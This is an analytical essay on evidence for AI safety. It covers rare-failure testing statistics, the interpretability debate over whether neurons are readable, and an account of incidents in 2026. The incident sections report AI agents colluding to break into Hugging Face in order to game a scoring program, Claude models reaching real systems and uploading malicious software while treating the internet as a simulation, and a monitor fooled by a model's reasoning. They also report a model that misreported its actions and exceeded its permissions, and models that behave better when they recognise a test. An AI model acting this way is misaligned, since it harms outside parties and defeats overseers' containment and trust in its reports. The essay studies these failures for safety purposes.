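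For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. By comparison, the general margin for a held-out test, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, needs nearly two trillion cases to narrow to one in a million.

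If a product has 1.2 billion weekly users, a failure rate of one per million users a week still means 1,200 failures a week. To show that the product fails less than once a week across all its users, testers would need 3.6 billion trials without a failure, each equivalent to a week's use by one person.

The cost of testing depends on what a trial involves. Three million short conversations at one cent each cost $30,000. Three million tasks on which a model works alone for hours, at $10 each, cost $30 million, and a model can do more damage during these longer tasks.

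Testers also have to grade every trial. If they use a program that misses half of all failures, three million passes show only that the failure rate is below two in a million. If the program raises a false alarm once in 10,000 trials, the testers have to check about 300 alarms by hand.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 1,000 scenarios and make 3,000 small variations of each. If the model treats all the variations of a scenario alike, the testers have in effect run only 1,000 trials. Even if they see no failures, they can't rule out that the model fails in up to 0.3% of scenarios.

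Testers can get by with fewer trials if they record more than whether the model passed, such as the probabilities it gave to answers it didn't choose. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, lists a 2026 paper by Aranguri and Pernice called *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. A thirtyfold reduction would cut three million trials to 100,000.

### What safety engineers ask for

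Safety engineers often work with much lower failure rates. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a lorry on a motorway, with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 300 million hours without a death. That is about 34,000 years for one lorry driving day and night, or nearly three and a half years for a fleet of 10,000. The test would have to start again after any significant change to the software.

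Engineers reach such figures partly through trials and partly by working out how each part can fail and calculating what would happen if it did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that fields such as control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system stable, made it possible to build aircraft and cars with an extremely low chance of failure. It says nobody can yet give similar guarantees for machine learning. People who want to make AI as safe as aviation through more testing are therefore copying only part of what aviation does.

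According to Dietterich, engineers usually begin by defining the conditions in which a system will operate, dividing them into scenarios and analysing the hazards in each. For a lorry, the scenarios might include rain, roadworks and merging traffic. A general-purpose AI model has no defined operating conditions outside narrow applications, and new technology keeps changing what people can do with the model.

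He also proposes a check that covers some cases nobody has tried. Take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and find the furthest that the network's output f strays from a straight line between them:

max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)) |

Suppose the network outputs 2 at x₁ and 4 at x₂. The straight line gives 3 at the halfway point, so an output of 9 there would suggest that the network has learned something odd. A small maximum deviation from the line rules out such surprises everywhere between x₁ and x₂, which no finite number of trials could do. But Dietterich warns that existing methods for calculating this maximum may not work on large networks. The check also covers only inputs between known cases, and it isn't obvious what lies halfway between two requests in English.

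### What more trials cannot cover

Like the margin for a held-out test, the rule of three applies only to new cases from the same source. Suppose a model always fails in one situation that arises in one in ten million cases from that source. There is a 74% chance that the situation never comes up in three million trials, and the testers would then correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. If one request in 1,000 later involves that situation, the model will fail at a thousand times the reported limit. Dietterich points out that errors can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on cases that the data covered poorly.

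More trials also cannot correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), another paper on Goodfire's list, describes this problem.

Dietterich recommends looking for anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. But near misses can be hard to recognise. In his example, a car has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car's records will show that it kept its distance. To recognise the near miss, engineers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. An AI agent's records could also show no problem if a colleague had quietly cancelled a harmful command. Dietterich adds that no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

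### Why anyone would look inside

A test shows what a network does with one input. People worried about safety often want to know whether any input would make it do something terrible. Suppose a program behaves well unless a request contains one particular code of 20 digits. There are 10²⁰ possible codes, so three million random trials have practically no chance of hitting the right one. Someone who reads the program will see a line that compares the request with a stored number. (A cunning programmer could store only a scrambled version of the code, and the reader would then find the lock but not the key.)

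A neural network has no such lines, so researchers first have to find units they can read. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but early work on them was discouraging. One neuron in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated functions.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents concepts with combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 million pairs, so the network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but no neuron means much on its own.

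Researchers therefore trained separate tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to find the combinations. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature they labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods in practical tasks such as detecting lies.

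### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous, changed his mind about it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. He thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

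Cammarata has stronger evidence than a reinterpretation of one neuron, which proves little by itself. He and Chris Olah had found a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car signal from those neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does, so the network can't have been using the dog neurons to store the car signal.

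He also retrained the model with more modern design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the retrained version 99–100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran short of neurons, these versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

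Cammarata thinks most of the neurons that still look polysemantic developed through a process he calls recursive generalisation. In his example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The Hindustan Times reports a similar exercise on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, while his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

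A random sample of 500 is large enough to put the 70% within about four percentage points, if everyone agrees on what counts as one meaning. The main difficulty is agreeing on this, and Cammarata says the share depends on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one meaning or several depends on how much of that weak activity one counts. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work a solid contribution but points out that the 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different ways of judging.

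### Would the description have predicted anything?

People are good at finding a theme after the fact. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then suggests that the link is that Italy manufactures them all. The example is meant to show that things that seem unrelated can turn out to share a meaning, but it also shows how easily an ingenious reader could find a meaning in things that really are unrelated.

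One can tell the difference by making predictions. A neuron that really tracks Italian products should respond to Italian coffee machines and ignore Swedish ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper that followed Cammarata's essay in November 2026. They report that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". They evaluated written descriptions of neurons partly by simulation (predicting a neuron's activity from its description) and partly by using the descriptions to make up new inputs. They also compared neurons with random directions in the model's internal activity, to check whether those looked meaningful too.

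*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as short descriptions that "predict and simulate strong activations". Such descriptions can still miss a neuron's rarer or weaker responses. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would nearly always be right, but it would fail in the kind of unusual case that testing also tends to miss.

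Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to what makes neurons fire and too little to what effect they then have. One neuron in a language model from Meta's Llama family pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would seem to do two unrelated jobs. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

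### The objection about combinations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

His deeper worry, as the Hindustan Times explains it, is that understanding each neuron separately wouldn't reveal a plan that involves several of them. For example, one neuron might respond to pointed objects and another to socks, and both descriptions could be correct, but the two firing together might stand for a step in a scheme to seize power.

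Small gaps in understanding can also leave a dangerous computation only partly understood. Suppose researchers understand 97% of a model's neurons, and such a computation uses 100 of them. If the gaps fall at random, the probability that they understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. They might not need all 100, since understanding most of the computation could be enough to recognise it. Cammarata also compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, because each part that researchers understand narrows down what the neighbouring parts can be. He suggests that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts relevant to safety.

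The number of neurons involved in a single step makes a quick solution seem unlikely. Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They set all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model seemed to rely on relatively few neurons at a time.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers failed to understand 3% of those, they would face over 8,000 unexplained neurons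 at every token. The number also rose with size in the three other families that inneratom-ai tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. The post is by little-known researchers, who have yet to publish their own check of the 90% claim.

A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence that the discarded neurons don't matter. At a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. In the earlier example of a behaviour that depends on one token in a million, ruining the model's prediction of that token raised the average loss by 0.0000045, about 13,000 times less. The experiment could have switched off every neuron behind such a behaviour.

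Superposition may also remain elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, partly because packing concepts together everywhere would cause too much interference. But she expects something similar to superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. If she's right, researchers could understand individual neurons and still struggle to follow what passes between them.

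### What readable neurons are already good for

An incomplete reading of a model's internals can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. This result is modest because a developer who only wants to detect harmful text can train the classifier without understanding anything about the model.

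Shone and Dunlap's result on unlearning is a better argument for looking inside. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at the neurons helped show how. A model that merely can't answer in the usual way could get the same test score as one that has forgotten, but it could still reveal the knowledge if someone found a way around the obstacle.

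Developers also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching, and can increasingly reason without writing the steps down.

Booth's article is mainly about a method from Goodfire that uses a model's internal activity during training. Researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. The method adds a probe, a very small model trained to recognise signs of cheating in the larger model's internal activity, and uses the probe's signal in the reward. Goodfire reports that this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models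 about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

The method has the same drawback as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent. After training, a probe that detects no dishonesty is weaker evidence that the model is honest than it was before, and developers would need to check with a different probe.

### What a reader could know and a theorist could not

Suppose that 99 training runs in 100 produce an honest model and one produces a schemer. A theory of averages, such as Simon and colleagues expect, might predict that proportion, but the developer would still have to find out which kind the latest run had produced. Since both kinds behave alike throughout training, the developer could tell them apart in time only by examining their internals.

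Looking inside a network also doesn't require knowing how it was trained. A government agency could examine a model it downloaded from a foreign company even if it had no access to the training data, which a theory of training would need.

However, developers can only look inside a network that already exists. A developer choosing between two sets of training data would like to know what each will do before paying for the training or creating something dangerous. Examining the current model helps a little, as Liu and colleagues found when they forecast the side effects of training on one value, but they were predicting small changes to an existing model. Predicting how a much larger model trained from scratch on different data will turn out requires knowledge of how training works.

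If researchers find the neurons responsible for deception in a model and switch them off, they have repaired only that model. Without knowing why training produced those neurons, they can't tell whether the next training run, or further training of the same model, will produce them again. They would have to constantly re-inspect any product that keeps learning after release.

### A blind test of reading

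The dispute over what counts as one meaning matters less if researchers agree to judge descriptions by how well they predict a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap come closest to this in their auditing. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into the model. The comparison needs an earlier version that the auditor can trust, which may not exist if the problem began in pretraining.

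For a harder test, the organisers would train many models whose behaviour the investigators could not guess. Some would have a planted behaviour that appears only in certain situations, and some would have acquired one unintentionally through training on ordinary-looking data like the sets that Ye and colleagues found. Others would have nothing wrong with them, so that investigators who always reported a problem would do badly.

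One team would get the models' parameters but couldn't run the models. A second team could run them as much as it liked, except in a set of reserved situations. A third team, made up of theorists, would get only the training data and a description of the training. All three would have the same amount of time. For each reserved situation, every team would write down the probability that the model would misbehave before the organisers ran it in that situation. The organisers could score the forecasts by squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 90% would get a penalty of 0.01 if the model misbehaved and 0.81 if it didn't.

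If the readers clearly beat the testers, especially on behaviours that appear only in the reserved situations, developers would have good reason to rely on interpretability where they can't safely test. If the testers did as well as the readers, readable neurons might be scientifically interesting but add little to safety. If the theorists won, which would be the most surprising result at present, developers could screen for some dangers before training a model.

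Some of the models would have to be large, because the number of neurons involved grows with model size. The investigators would also need to test many models, because the rule of three applies to them as well. If they found every hidden behaviour in 30 models, their miss rate could still be as high as one in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 models without a miss.

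## What went wrong in the incidents of 2026, and whether a theory would have prevented it

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations during tests. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these organisations, so the incidents don't support the idea that the main danger is people misusing AI. They could still support the weaker claim that ordinary controls are enough to prevent disaster.

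Four kinds of cause may have contributed: behaviour that nobody predicted from the training, faulty containment, slow detection or disclosure, and commercial pressure. Several of these can combine to produce one incident. If better containment would have stopped an agent, the faulty containment is one cause, and whatever led the agent to try to get past it is another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

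In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine the records, and they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

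Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in partly to help the other agents.

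OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It reviewed the records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model and had sometimes earned rewards. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to working together through improvised channels. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that explanation, because the agreed terms of the independent investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

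Some of this could have been foreseen. Anthropic's experiments in 2025 had already shown that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks may misbehave more widely. But those experiments gave no way to predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack, or how much cheating in training would lead to one.

Containment failed because the agents all had access to one shared software service, which had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Detection failed several times, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

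| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
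| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

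Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators blame commercial pressure, and the evidence for it is thin, especially since the main model wasn't a future product. The restart only two days after staff discovered the takeover might suggest such pressure, as might OpenAI's statement that its controls balanced security against usefulness.

Better engineering would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial models reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own tests, done with hindsight. Someone could also have stopped the evaluation in June without any new technology, and a rule requiring an outside review after a serious containment failure might have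 prevented the restart on 7 July.

A theory of generalisation might have helped OpenAI predict what rewarding such cheating would lead to. But OpenAI discovered some of the rewarded cheating only after the incident. Even with the complete theory imagined earlier, OpenAI would have needed an accurate description of the training, and someone would have had to ask what thousands of agents with impossible tasks would do with a shared service.

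### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

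Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in its September alignment assessment of the incidents and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now also blames biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

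In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository used by programmers worldwide. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the recorded run, adding stronger hints that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training. One possibility resembles the CoinRun experiment, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Many of Anthropic's training environments were simulations, so a model could learn to assume that it was in one whenever it was unsure, and training would rarely correct it. But an automated classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of training episodes early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so training does not seem to have steadily strengthened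 the habit. Cheating at OpenAI did increase during training, and a useful theory would have to explain the difference.

Anthropic's account also contains the best evidence of something like commercial pressure. The company had developed training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible to complete. The model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees had found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. "Commercial pressure" is partly an inference, because Anthropic writes about usability and what users would prefer, not about sales.

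A theory could have helped most with this decision. Anthropic had little evidence that the tasks would work and was not confident it could predict all their effects. It needed to know how a change in the training data would affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory to explain.

A better test could also have helped. Anthropic later built one that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, compared with about 2.8 for a copy trained with more tasks designed to teach good conduct. However, Anthropic learned what to test for only from the incidents. The copy still showed some biased reasoning, and three of the four incidents involved other models.

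Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Checking the connection before each test requires no theory of generalisation. Monitoring is less certain to work, because one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

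Slow detection may have mattered even more. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed until August. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so if Anthropic had found the January incident promptly and corrected the partner's configuration, it could have prevented the other three. A rule requiring companies to check the records of dangerous tests soon after running them would have directly addressed the slow detection.

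### Flawed training tasks

Both companies suspect that flawed training tasks contributed to the misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings. Anthropic doesn't say why it was producing environments so quickly, but competition to build more capable models is an obvious possible reason.

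To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. It then put the model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The break-in was easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

The experiment is good evidence that removing flawed tasks makes this kind of attack less likely, even if nobody can explain exactly how the cheating generalises. But the eight models that never attacked included Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems. In another Anthropic simulation, based on the company's own incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. A developer who ran only the first simulation would have been badly misled about the model.

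Anthropic's newest models did better in the second simulation, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. They also showed less biased reasoning, although Anthropic had not closely tracked this during training. Anthropic had predicted neither the improvement nor the original problem. The models may also have correctly recognised that the situation was simulated.

### The pauses that followed

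After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

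The companies made these decisions separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the pauses show that a company can accept a delay even then. But each company decided for itself what had to change before work resumed.

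In September, despite the new controls, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports. OpenAI stopped that training run and suspended other work in which its most capable models used tools. The incident was much less serious than the one in July, and OpenAI responded more decisively, as a company learning from failure should, but the people who strengthened the controls had still missed a gap.

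### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It did not always report its actions accurately and tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. OpenAI treats the decision as separate from the September training incident, and nobody has blamed faulty containment or slow detection.

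OpenAI cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, when commercial pressure should have favoured going ahead. But that pressure may have contributed to the fault earlier. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training for persistence may therefore have weakened the model's restraint, but this is an inference, and OpenAI has yet to establish the cause.

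Anthropic's experience is a reason not to assume a trade-off between persistence and restraint in models. The company had worried that its tasks with legitimate obstacles were making Mythos 5 lazy, but later concluded that these tasks were not particularly responsible for the laziness. With a theory that predicted the effects of training, developers could tell when they really have to choose between a persistent model and a restrained one.

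Supporters of engineering practice can point out that testing caught the fault and prevented the model's release. Supporters of theory can reply that OpenAI had already trained the model and planned its release, apparently without foreseeing the fault. Preventing the fault would have required a reliable forecast or a lucky choice of training. OpenAI followed its own standard, so stronger rules weren't needed this time, but they would matter if a company in a weaker financial position got the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

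### What further disclosure would decide

OpenAI could start by naming the tests. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify them. If OpenAI designed them after July to look for agents that overstep their authority, they caught a kind of failure it already knew about. If they were general tests that revealed something nobody was looking for, that would be better evidence that testing can catch unexpected failures.

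It would also help to know what OpenAI's researchers expected. If they wrote down a forecast before training and the model's results fell far outside it, the fault would be a clear example of unpredicted generalisation. If someone had instead correctly forecast the fault from a smaller training run, developers might be able to anticipate such faults without a general theory.

The most useful disclosure would be the cause of the fault. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether misconduct comes from particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the planned remedies would work. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could retrain the model without the suspected cause and publish the results, including any new faults. If the fault disappeared and the model stayed persistent, ordinary engineering would have solved the problem. If the fault came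 back in another form, or removing it damaged something apparently unrelated, the case for a theory would be stronger.

One cancelled release is weak evidence of how often testing works. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the severe misalignment in Mythos 5, so the public record contains at least one success and one failure. To estimate the success rate, we would need companies to publish the faults they found after release as well as those they caught beforehand. Even if tests had caught nine of the first ten known faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the ten were a random sample of all faults, which they wouldn't be, because faults that nobody has found can't be included.
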